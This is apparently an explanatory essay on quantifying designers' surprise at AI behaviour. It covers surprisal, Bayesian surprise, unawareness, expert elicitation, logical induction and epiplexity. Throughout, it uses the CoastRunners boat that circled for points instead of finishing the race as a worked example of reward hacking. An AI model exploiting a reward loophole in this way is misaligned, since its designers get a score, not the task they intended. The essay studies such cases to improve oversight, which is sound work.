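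A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected to adding up the probabilities of all the better outcomes, as p-values do. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024. The commenter wanted to divide the probability of the actual event without optimisation by its probability with optimisation. The objection seems right if the aim is to decide between explanations, and the update from H1 to H2 already compares probabilities in this way. C is 140 times as probable under the loophole hypothesis as under H1, and D is twice as probable.

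It is also not obvious where R should come from. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what exactly "a million random tries" means. For the boat, random tries might be random joystick movements, random settings of an untrained network, or random choices among sensible routes, and each gives a different number of bits. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is practically the entire problem. Another objected that, on a measure like this, someone who writes an optimisation algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to deny that it optimises. A defender gave a reply that works only once R has been chosen, which is that the measure is calculated as if there were no optimiser, so knowing about the real one makes the result less surprising to a person but no less optimised.

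A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews attempts to use utilities, which are numbers that express the strength of preferences. In one attempt, adding an imaginary terrible outcome with zero probability can make the optimisation power of every other outcome as low as one likes. In another, by John Wentworth, multiplying all the utilities by ten multiplies the number of bits by ten, even though the preferences stay the same.

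Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from how impressive a solution looks to people. Someone who finds a solution obvious gives it a high probability, so they are not impressed when a machine finds an equally good one, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. People also count effort differently. Deep Blue's programmers saw the chess computer as a single achievement, though it had to search for good moves in every game. A designer's surprise at a clever result is closer to impressiveness than to optimisation power, because it depends on what the designer could have thought of, which the reference distribution in optimisation power does not include.

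## What the designer's model must specify

The boat designer had four outcomes, two hypotheses, a weight on each hypothesis, and a probability for every outcome under each hypothesis. Designers of real systems have to supply all of these themselves, and each missing item spoils the scores in a different way.

### Outcomes and their level of detail

The outcomes on the designer's list must cover everything that might happen, and no two may overlap. B (crashing) and C (scoring points without finishing) overlap, because the real CoastRunners boat did both when it hit other boats while circling for targets. Filing that run under B gives it 2.43 bits of surprisal, and filing it under C gives it 4.65. The designer needs a rule, written in advance, for which entry takes precedence.

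The level of detail can change the score much more. Suppose the designer replaces C with 100 entries, one for each route by which the boat could collect points without finishing, and considers the routes equally likely under both hypotheses. Each route then has a probability of 0.0003975 and a surprisal of 11.30 bits, which is 6.64 bits (log₂ 100) more than C had. Any of these routes now has a higher surprisal than D, which was almost 3 bits above C, even though the boat's behaviour hasn't changed. Subtracting the entropy offsets little of this increase, because the split raises the entropy by only 0.26 bits. Weaver's surprise index rises from 15.8 to about 1,578.

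Bayesian surprise stays at 3.29 bits. The probability of C is divided by 100 under both hypotheses, so the route is still 140 times as probable under the loophole hypothesis as under H1, and the designer's beliefs change by the same amount as before.

This holds only if knowing the route doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose H2 puts half of its 0.70 on the lagoon loop, because targets reappear there, while H1 still spreads its 0.005 evenly over the 100 routes. The lagoon loop then has a surprisal of 5.83 bits and a Bayesian surprise of 4.28 bits, close to the maximum of 4.32. In this case the finer list includes a distinction the designer would want to know about.

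A list can also be too coarse. If the designer had merged A and C into "keeps going without crashing", a boat that circled for points would have a surprisal of 0.30 bits and a Bayesian surprise of less than 0.001.

No level of detail is the correct one, but designers can nest their entries instead of choosing a single level. They give a probability to C, then a probability to each route given C. The surprisals add (4.65 bits for C and 6.64 for the route), so readers can use whichever level they care about and compare two systems at the same level.

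### "Anything else"

Without a catch-all outcome, the probabilities of the listed outcomes sum to 1, so anything off the list has zero probability and infinite surprisal. With the catch-all D on the list, every unlisted event scores 7.57 bits, whether the boat parks at the starting line or triggers a bug that freezes the game. Each such event is at most as probable as the whole catch-all, so its own surprisal is at least 7.57 bits.

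The score therefore depends on a probability for which the designer may have very little evidence. D would score 9.97 bits at a probability of one in 1,000, and 19.93 bits at one in a million. Past experience gives some guidance: if a team kept lists for 60 earlier systems and three of those systems did something not on their lists, the team has a reason to start near 5 per cent.

Designers can also add a catch-all hypothesis, "some other account of how the system works", but they have to make up the probabilities it assigns. Suppose a designer moves 0.01 of weight from H1 to a third hypothesis, under which A, B, C and D are equally likely. The Bayesian surprise of D then rises from 0.025 bits to 1.27 bits. This partly answers the complaint that Bayesian surprise ignores results that none of the designer's theories can explain. But the higher figure depends on an arbitrary choice, and a designer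 who reports it should say so.

### Probabilities, rival hypotheses and a date

Every entry needs a probability above zero, because a zero can make surprisal infinite and Bayesian surprise undefined. If every hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of zero, Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero, so there are no updated beliefs to compare with the old ones.

Surprisal can be calculated from a single hypothesis, but adding others can change it. If the boat designer had never thought of the loophole and had held only H1, C would have had a probability of 0.005 and a surprisal of 7.64 bits, the same as D. C's Bayesian surprise would have been zero, the lowest possible value, because a designer with only one hypothesis gives it a weight of 1 before and after any result. A report of zero bits of Bayesian surprise therefore can't be interpreted without the list of hypotheses.

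A designer who thinks of the loophole only after watching the boat circle might be tempted to add H2 and calculate the score anyway. The result depends on the weight they claim to have given it:

| Weight on H2 | Surprisal of C | Bayesian surprise of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.64 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 7.46 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 4.65 | 3.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.94 |

Nobody could check which row reflects what the designer actually expected, so the record needs a date earlier than the observation. It should also state what the designer had seen by then, because someone who has watched half the training run has a different predictive model from someone who has only read the reward code.

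### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Surprisal calculated from a probability density depends on the coordinate as well as the unit. Suppose the course is 1,200 metres long and the designer considers every finishing time between 60 and 120 seconds equally likely. The density is 1/60 per second, so every finish scores 5.91 bits. A colleague with identical beliefs records average speed in metres per second. On her scale the density is 0.05 at the fastest finish and 0.2 at the slowest, because one second changes the speed of a fast boat more than that of a slow one. She therefore scores the fastest finish at 4.32 bits and the slowest at 2.32, while the designer scores them equally.

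The density in a new coordinate is the old density divided by the factor by which the change stretches the scale at that point. With several coordinates, the factor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, apply this rule to programs that flag low-density points as unusual. They prove that, for almost any positive score assigned to the points, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points even if the overall distribution has to stay the same. The proofs assume that the density is known perfectly, so better estimates would not help. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a case where a change of variables makes a search for low-density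 signals fail, because the ordinary background data then line up closely with the signal.

KL divergence doesn't change with the coordinates, because it uses the ratio of two densities at the same point and a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. Bayesian surprise is therefore the same whether the designer records seconds or metres per second. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for the same reason, but point out that these ratios require a guess about how the anomalies are distributed, which for the boat designer is H2.

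TransferLab, a site that reviews machine-learning papers, reports that a conference rejected this paper mainly because the reviewers did not accept that anomaly detection should be independent of coordinates. Their view is reasonable for a designer's surprise, since an engineer who thinks in lap times may find a fast lap no stranger than a slow one. The coordinate is then part of the predictive model, so the designer has to record it. Dividing the scale into intervals makes the probabilities independent of the coordinate but dependent on where the designer puts the boundaries. Le Lan and Dinh note a similar problem with text, where the probabilities depend on choices such as how a model splits words into tokens, the units it processes.

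### Outcomes nobody had conceived of

Designers leave some outcomes off the list through haste and others because they have never thought of them. Economists call the second case unawareness. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty (Savage, 1954) assumes that people know every possible state of the world from the start, so new information can only rule states out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) develops a theory in which the list of states can grow.

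They build the states from the acts a person could choose and the consequences that could follow. Each state specifies what every act would lead to. Suppose the boat designer can reward the boat either for hitting targets or for progress round the course, and has thought of two consequences, finishing and crashing. There are then four states. If the designer also thinks of scoring without finishing, there are nine. If the designer instead thinks of a third way to reward the boat, there are eight, because each of the original four splits in two.

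People can also discover a link between an act and a consequence they already knew about. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. In the theory's terms, the doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but gave zero probability to any connection between them. CoastRunners is probably another example, since OpenAI's team knew that targets earned points and presumably knew that a boat could go round in circles.

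After any of these discoveries, the theory requires old possibilities to keep their relative probabilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule as

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

where E and F are any two events the person already knew about, π₀ gives their probabilities before the discovery and π₁ gives them after it. Suppose a designer gave finishing 0.8 and crashing 0.2, then thought of scoring without finishing and gave it 0.1. The other two should fall to 0.72 and 0.18. The name comes from the fact that Bayesian updating does the opposite. If the designer later ruled out the new outcome, finishing and crashing would return to 0.8 and 0.2.

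The theory does not explain where the 0.1 comes from. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where priors come from either. That is a fair defence of a theory of rational belief, but it doesn't help anyone calculate a surprisal. The 0.1 would also be the wrong figure to use, because the designer arrived at it after having the idea. Surprisal is calculated from a probability assigned before that, and the designer could not have assigned one then.

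Even the requirement that a new possibility get some probability is an extra assumption, which *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) calls "wariness". In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) show that if the results of different acts are statistically independent, a person can work out all the new probabilities by also learning how likely each act is to have the newly discovered consequence. They expect independence to hold for groundwater contamination from fracking and fires from imported gas, but not for catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. Two boats trained on the same reward resemble the HIV case, because both can exploit the same loopholes.

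Philosophers dispute the rule about ratios. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether the Bayesian practice of leaving unaffected beliefs unchanged extends to new possibilities. In an abstract for a Stockholm University seminar, Stefánsson says that the rule does not hold in general and that he and Steele defend a more restricted one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks Anna Mahtani's counterexamples show that people must first revise what they are aware of and then assign new probabilities.

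The rule could fail in the boat example, where finishing is about 4.2 times as likely as crashing under H1 but only 2.2 times as likely under H2. A designer who realises that the boat could score without finishing may start to doubt H1, and that doubt should lower the ratio. Similarly, Schipper (2025) shows formally that a person who is even slightly unsure of her prior may switch to a different one when she becomes aware of a new event, and so appear to break the rule.

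The 2013 theory also assumes that people think their list is complete. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that the theory left out beliefs about becoming aware, which Karni and Vierø added later. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) includes a consequence that means "none of the above". Two acts and two ordinary consequences then give nine states. The person can fully describe only four of them, but she can have a belief about how likely the other five are. Karni and Vierø require that people be able to describe every bet in advance and settle it afterwards, so she cannot bet on a particular consequence she cannot describe.

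This supports using a catch-all outcome. Two people can settle a bet that "the boat will do something that isn't on this list", so the designer can reasonably attach a probability to that outcome, but not to the unknown behaviours within it. Discovering one of those behaviours doesn't necessarily make the catch-all's probability fall. Karni and Vierø contrast the exploration of the Earth, where each discovery left fewer regions to find, with the discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA, which made people think they knew less than they had supposed. A team that has watched its boat circle a lagoon could sensibly raise the probability of "anything else" for its next system.

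### Actions or results

A to D describe how a race turns out. The designer could instead have listed the boat's actions, such as each turn it makes. A capable system's behaviour can be expected under one list and unexpected under the other.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky, a weak player, can predict either man's next move only by looking for the best move he can see, so he would make the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict the turns but expects to arrive at the airport. Suppose a passenger considers left, right and straight on equally likely at each of 20 junctions, and gives arriving at the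 airport a probability of 0.99. The driver's route then has a surprisal of 31.7 bits, while the arrival has about 0.01 bits.

The passenger can predict the arrival because he knows where the driver wants to go and trusts him to find the way. OpenAI's team could likewise have predicted that its boat would get a high score. The team wrongly expected the boat to finish the race because it had misjudged which results the reward favoured. A model that lists results therefore makes a capable system look predictable only to observers who are right about the system's goal.

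Yudkowsky also proposed a randomised player, a computer that chooses each legal move with the probability that he thinks Kasparov would choose it. He assigns the same probabilities to the next move whether he faces Kasparov or the computer, so any given move has the same surprisal. But he expects to lose to Kasparov and to beat the computer easily. A move he considered very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, there is probably a good reason for it that Yudkowsky has missed.

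Neither the surprisal of a single move nor its Bayesian surprise can distinguish ingenuity from noise. For an observer who doesn't know whether the ingenious player or the random one is moving, any single move is equally probable under both hypotheses. It therefore doesn't change the observer's beliefs about which one it is, but the result of the game would change them a great deal. Yudkowsky can hold such different expectations about moves and results because, as he says, he has not worked out a probability distribution over entire games. Such limits on what an observer can calculate need separate treatment.

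One reader spotted a contradiction in the story. Yudkowsky says the computer will sometimes make an opening move that Kasparov never would, but it can only make moves to which Yudkowsky gave a probability above zero. By "never" he must have meant "hardly ever". Designers also use "never" this loosely, so anyone who records it as a probability of zero risks producing an infinite surprisal the designer did not intend.

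Other readers argued about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Yudkowsky had said that someone who assigns a probability of 1/37 to each of 37 legal moves is perfectly calibrated, though not very useful. One reader objected, giving the example of a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. A forecast of 50 per cent for each side would count as calibrated, since exactly half of those predictions come true. Changing the forecast to 49.9 per cent heads and 50.1 per cent tails would make it terribly calibrated, because the 49.9 per cent predictions would come true 99 per cent of the time.

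Another reader suggested calling forecasters overconfident when their excess surprisal is positive. A critic replied that a correct forecast of 99 per cent heads would then look slightly underconfident after heads and very overconfident after tails. Averaging over many trials doesn't fully solve this. Suppose three outcomes occur 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and a forecaster gives them 45, 45 and 10 per cent. The forecaster's excess surprisal averages zero even though two of the three probabilities are wrong. Their average surprisal is 1.37 bits, while the true probabilities would give 1.30. An average excess of zero is therefore weak evidence that designers understand their systems. Average surprisal is a better test for comparing forecasters on the same outcomes, because no forecast has a lower expected surprisal than the true probabilities.

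Designers may also be unable to write a complete list of actions. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A beginner cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than the observer, because it may search options that people find hard to think about. Yudkowsky believes this is true of most anecdotes about surprising algorithms.

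In the extreme case, the observer would not recognise the strategy as a solution even after seeing it. Yudkowsky's example is somebody from the eleventh century shown a sketch of an air conditioner. That person could still have listed "the house gets cooler" as a possible result and given it a probability. A list of results is more practical for such systems, if it also includes side effects the designers would care about, because a harmful shortcut and an ordinary solution can both end in "task completed".

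### Whose beliefs to score

Members of a team may disagree about what their system will do. Suppose two engineers each give C a probability of 0.005, and a colleague who has studied the reward gives it 0.40. If the boat then scores points without finishing, the surprisal is 7.64 bits for each engineer and 1.32 bits for the colleague. The team's surprisal depends on the method used to combine the individual figures.

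Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.137, or 2.87 bits. Averaging the three surprisals gives 5.54 bits. The difference, 2.67 bits, is a Bayesian surprise in the prior-relative-to-posterior direction. Each person is a hypothesis with an equal starting weight, and the difference measures how far the result should shift trust towards the colleague. Another method is to average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the only entries are C and not-C, this gives C a probability of 0.025, or 5.32 bits. With this method, one person can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, because the combined probability is then also zero.

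The best-informed member's forecast shows whether anyone in the team knew enough to expect the result, whereas an average may be a compromise that nobody believed. The team has to choose that member before the result is known, by expertise or past accuracy, because picking the most accurate forecaster afterwards always gives the lowest surprisal in the team. If the colleague's warning never reached the person who approved the training run, the approver's own forecast matters more for finding out what went wrong. Publishing all the individual forecasts lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

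Few people can say offhand whether they think an outcome has a probability of 0.005 or 0.02, so getting the forecasts takes some care. Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for turning what people know into probabilities. Typically, the facilitator and participants first agree on exactly what each outcome means. Each participant then gives probabilities privately, so that the most senior person doesn't decide the result. They explain their reasons to one another and privately give a second set of probabilities. The facilitator may combine these with equal weights, or give more weight to people who did well on test questions with known answers.

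To elicit a single probability, the facilitator can ask whether the designer would rather win 100 dollars if the boat does C or if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. The facilitator changes the number of red balls until the designer has no preference, and that number divided by 100 is the designer's probability. Very small probabilities need a larger bag or a question about frequencies, such as how many of 10,000 similar training runs would end in C.

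Bayesian surprise requires more answers from the designer. With four outcomes, a forecast needs three probabilities, since the fourth follows from the rest. With two hypotheses, the designer must give three probabilities for each and one weight, or seven numbers in total. If the designer splits C into 100 routes, the total rises to 205. The facilitator can also ask for the overall forecast and compare it with the one the hypotheses imply. A large discrepancy suggests that the designer doesn't actually rely on the stated hypotheses.

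The interview can also remove the surprise it is supposed to measure. A designer who has never thought of circling for points will think of it on reading "scores points without finishing" on the facilitator's list. It is therefore safer to collect the designer's own list, with a probability for "anything else", before showing them any other list.

When nobody recorded the designers' expectations, an investigator can use a stand-in model. One option is a reference policy, such as an earlier version of the system or a group of human players, whose recorded behaviour gives a frequency for each outcome. Another is a statistical model fitted to the behaviour of many similar systems. If this model produces probability densities, its scores will depend on the coordinates used to describe the behaviour, however accurate the model is. A third calculates what a competent system pursuing the designers'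 intended goal would do, allowing for some mistakes, and gives everything else a low probability. The investigator can also use a language model to forecast the system's behaviour from the design documents.

Each of these compares the system's behaviour with something other than the designers' beliefs, and only experiments can show how closely that substitute matches them. If human players usually finish the race, comparison with their play would make the lagoon loop look very unexpected, even if a designer had predicted it. A language model would understate how unexpected the loop was if its training text included accounts of CoastRunners, because it would effectively be forecasting after the result was known.

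## Surprise at results that could have been calculated

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replied that machines surprised him all the time because he did his calculations hastily or not at all. He would assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget that he had assumed it, and be surprised by the experiment. He thought the objection came from a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, which is to assume that when a mind learns a fact, all the consequences of that fact occur to it at once.

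The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing turned a remark about originating things into one about surprising him. The complaint is fair, since an engineer who guesses a voltage badly can be surprised even though nothing original has happened. But a measure of designers' surprise doesn't have to settle whether the machine deserves credit, and for measuring surprise, Turing's remark about consequences is the important one.

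The designer of an AI system may have its code, its training data and its random seed, the number from which the program generates all its apparently random choices. If the hardware adds no randomness, these determine the result. A designer who could work out every consequence would give that result a probability of 1, and its surprisal would be zero. Real designers with all three are still surprised, usually because the only practical way to calculate the result is to run the training they were trying to predict.

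### The ideal reasoner in probability theory

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program we know. We might be unsure of the output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input, and thinking can't tell us how the coin landed. Or we might be unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't done the calculation. This second kind is logical uncertainty, which we can remove by thinking alone.

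Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Under its laws, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who obeys these laws must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

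The same argument applies to the boat designer. The reward code and the layout of the track determine whether the reward has a loophole, so a designer who knows both and assigns the loophole a probability of 0.05 is breaking the rules of probability. Ian Hacking and others proposed relaxing the law until somebody proves that A implies B. This permits the 0.05 but doesn't help anyone decide between 0.05 and 0.5.

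### The universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general-purpose predictor in 1964 that might seem to offer a neutral standard for how surprising any behaviour is. Every possible program is a candidate explanation of the data, and a program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that produce it. This predictor does as well as any that a computer could run, up to a constant amount of error.

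A closely related quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long, yet it would output a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction.

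Solomonoff's probabilities have the same problem. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the data, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever do so. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards the right answer but doesn't show how much is missing. Proof doesn't help much either, since Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes.

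Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time, is computable. But a universal predictor would be the wrong observer for this purpose even if it ran instantly. Given the code, data and seed, the shortest description of what the boat does is an instruction to run the code, so the behaviour has almost no complexity, even though the designer couldn't do the calculation needed to predict it.

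### One generator and four observers

Suppose the boat's training program picks its random moves with a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. Four observers try to predict those bits one at a time.

| Observer | Surprisal of the next bit | Surprisal of all the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Has the code and seed, and runs the generator | 0 | 0 |
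| Has the code and seed, but must answer before the generator could finish | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Has only the code, with unlimited computing power | 1 at first, then 0 | 128 |
| Has only the code, with ordinary computing power | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The third observer tries all 2^128 seeds and discards those that don't fit the bits seen so far. Each early bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after roughly 128 bits only the right seed is left and no later bit is surprising. The fourth observer has the same information but cannot search that many seeds, so the millionth bit is as surprising as the first. The second observer is most like an AI designer, who has everything needed to calculate the answer except time.

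The last row assumes that the generator is secure. This means that no algorithm running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can tell its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to no such algorithm being able to predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. The second row needs a further assumption, that someone who has the seed has no shortcut for computing a late bit.

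Turing gave a similar example, a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one. For an observer who considers all sixteen-figure replies equally likely, each has a surprisal of about 53 bits. Anyone with a copy of the program could have reduced that to zero by running it on the machine for two seconds.

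### A fixed family of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reasoner with an observer who has to choose from a fixed set of predictors, called the predictive family V. A predictor f takes some side information x, such as a description of the design, and gives a probability to every outcome y. The family must also let the observer ignore the side information. The V-entropy of the outcomes is the lowest average surprisal that any member of the family can achieve:

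H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information that X carries about Y, or V-information, is the amount by which it lowers this figure:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the V-entropy for an observer with no side information. If V contains every possible function, these become Shannon's entropy and mutual information. If V is smaller, the V-entropy is the same or higher.

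Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message carries exactly as much information about its subject as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a family of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted message carries almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. In Shannon's theory, processing data can never increase the information it carries about something else, so the theory cannot measure what an observer gains by decrypting a message or by working out what a reward function leads to.

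Invented figures for the boat illustrate this. A team has records of 200 earlier boats, half rewarded for hitting targets and half for progress round the course. In the first group 40 boats circled for points, and in the second 2 did. The team's family contains every rule that assigns a probability of circling to each type of reward. If the team doesn't know a boat's reward, its best forecast is a 0.21 probability of circling, and the V-entropy is 0.74 bits. Knowing the reward lowers the entropy to 0.56 bits, so the type of reward carries about 0.19 bits of usable information.

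A designer will also want a figure for a single boat, which the pointwise version of the measure gives. It is the surprisal without the side information minus the surprisal with it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a paper on influencing the choices of AI systems, restates this definition from earlier work.

If a boat circles and its reward is for targets, knowing the reward lowers the surprisal of the circling from 2.25 bits to 1.32, a pointwise gain of 0.93. If its reward is for progress, knowing the reward raises the surprisal to 5.64 bits, so the pointwise figure is −3.39. The second boat is the one to investigate, because knowing its reward made the team expect the circling less.

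The method requires the designer to supply a list of outcomes, a family of predictors and many earlier systems with known results. The error in the estimate typically shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of these systems, so halving the error takes four times as many. A laboratory that trains hundreds of similar agents could get a usable score, but the first system of a new kind has no earlier examples.

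The score also assumes that the observer has found the best predictor in the family. Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the time an observer may spend using a predictor but ignores the time needed to find it. The score will underestimate the surprise of a team that hasn't analysed its own records.

### Prices for unproved statements

Logical induction addresses the case of a designer who has the code but lacks the time to calculate what it will do. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices for the statements that are still undecided.

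Traders then try to exploit those prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, and the reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits. For example, if the price of a statement kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must converge.

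The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders into one firm, limits how much each trader can lose, and searches for prices at which the firm would make almost no profit.

The paper proves that if a sequence of statements looks random to every strategy of this kind, and a fraction p of them are true, the reasoner's probabilities approach p. Until it had time to calculate a very late digit of π, the reasoner would give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent, so a 7 would have a surprisal of 3.32 bits. The second observer in the table would give each bit of the generator a probability of about one half, which is why the surprisal there is 1 bit.

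*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if the shares paid out only when a statement was proved, their prices would measure how likely the statement is to be provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares across every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the prover has established so far. The prices of rival outcomes can then approach a total of 1 before anyone knows which will happen, as a designer's list requires.

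A designer would have to write the system, its seed and each outcome as statements in a formal language, and choose a theorem prover and a day on which to read the reasoner's probability. The surprisal would depend on the day chosen, so the record would need to state how long the reasoner had run as well as the date.

In practice nobody can get a score this way. The guarantees hold only in the long run and do not cover a single statement on a given day. No program can calculate in general how long the prices of provable statements will take to approach 1, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The authors call their account "ultimately impractical". The account does show that a designer can hold sensible probabilities about a result that the code already determines, which standard probability theory seemed to rule out.

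The paper also shows that correct probabilities can look badly calibrated, which matters when checking designers' forecasts. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit decides whether the statements in a group are all true or all false. The right probability for each statement is 50 per cent, but a reasoner who gives it will look badly calibrated most of the time, because long runs of statements turn out the same way. A careful designer could look just as bad when forecasting a thousand training runs that share one flawed reward.

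### Structure and apparent randomness

Some surprises would disappear if the designers studied the system for longer, while others would remain at any effort they could afford. Finzi and colleagues try to separate the two. For an observer who can spend at most T steps of computing, they look for the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of −log₂ P(X))

among programs that can both generate data and calculate probabilities within T steps. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the average surprisal that remains.

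A long string of fair coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that simply alternates 0 and 1 has little of either. The million bits from a secure generator have a Shannon entropy of only 128 bits, because the seed fixed them in advance. But a polynomial-time observer effectively cannot distinguish them from random bits, so for that observer they count as almost pure entropy.

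The paper's experiments with cellular automata show that the length of a program reveals little about how predictable its output will be. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update together by a rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on 64 cells from random starts, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly, but made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54 they improved slowly and kept improving, which gave it by far the highest epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, and someone who saw only the rules would have had no obvious way to predict these differences.

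In a further test with rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate rows before answering. They did worse than models that predicted the last row directly until the amount of computing passed a certain threshold. Then they suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Models that predicted directly apparently had to learn about the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Similarly, somebody who wants to predict Langton's ant without running it has to learn about its highways.

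*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that if a learner receives a simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output given that code can collapse. A designer who has the code and enough time to run it is in this position. A designer with less time may still have a great deal to learn, as the rule 54 experiment suggests.

Researchers can estimate epiplexity from a training run by adding up how much the model's loss, or average surprisal, exceeded its final value at each step. A more rigorous method trains a second model on the first one's output, but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, so figures from the two methods are not comparable. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method provides a signal for each batch of data with little computation.

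To use epiplexity, a designer would need to set a computing budget and generate many outputs from the system. Epiplexity describes the whole collection rather than a single output, but the best program found while calculating it assigns each output a probability, from which a surprisal can be calculated. This is the surprisal for an observer who has already studied the system as thoroughly as the budget allows. Subtracting it from the designer's own surprisal would indicate how much of the surprise more study could have prevented.

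### Events that are simpler to describe than to produce

Jean-Louis Dessalles, who with Bonabeau linked emergence to shorter descriptions, starts from what people find remarkable. His simplicity theory, as *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) presents it, defines the unexpectedness of a situation s as

U(s) = C_w(s) − C(s)

The generation complexity C_w(s) is the length in bits of the simplest causal story that would produce s. The description complexity C(s) is the length of the shortest description of s that the observer can give. *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) treats the two as outputs of separate machines, one modelling the world and the other the mind.

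A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, all equally likely. Each has a surprisal of 23.7 bits and an excess surprisal of zero, yet people would be astonished by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Simplicity theory explains this by measuring unexpectedness as the bits needed to produce a result minus the bits needed to describe it. Every draw takes 23.7 bits to produce, and an ordinary draw takes about as many to describe, so its unexpectedness is close to zero. If "the first six numbers" takes 5 bits, the unexpectedness of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is 18.7 bits. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (2011) treats such a value as equivalent to a run of coin tosses, which here gives a subjective probability of about 1 in 437,000.

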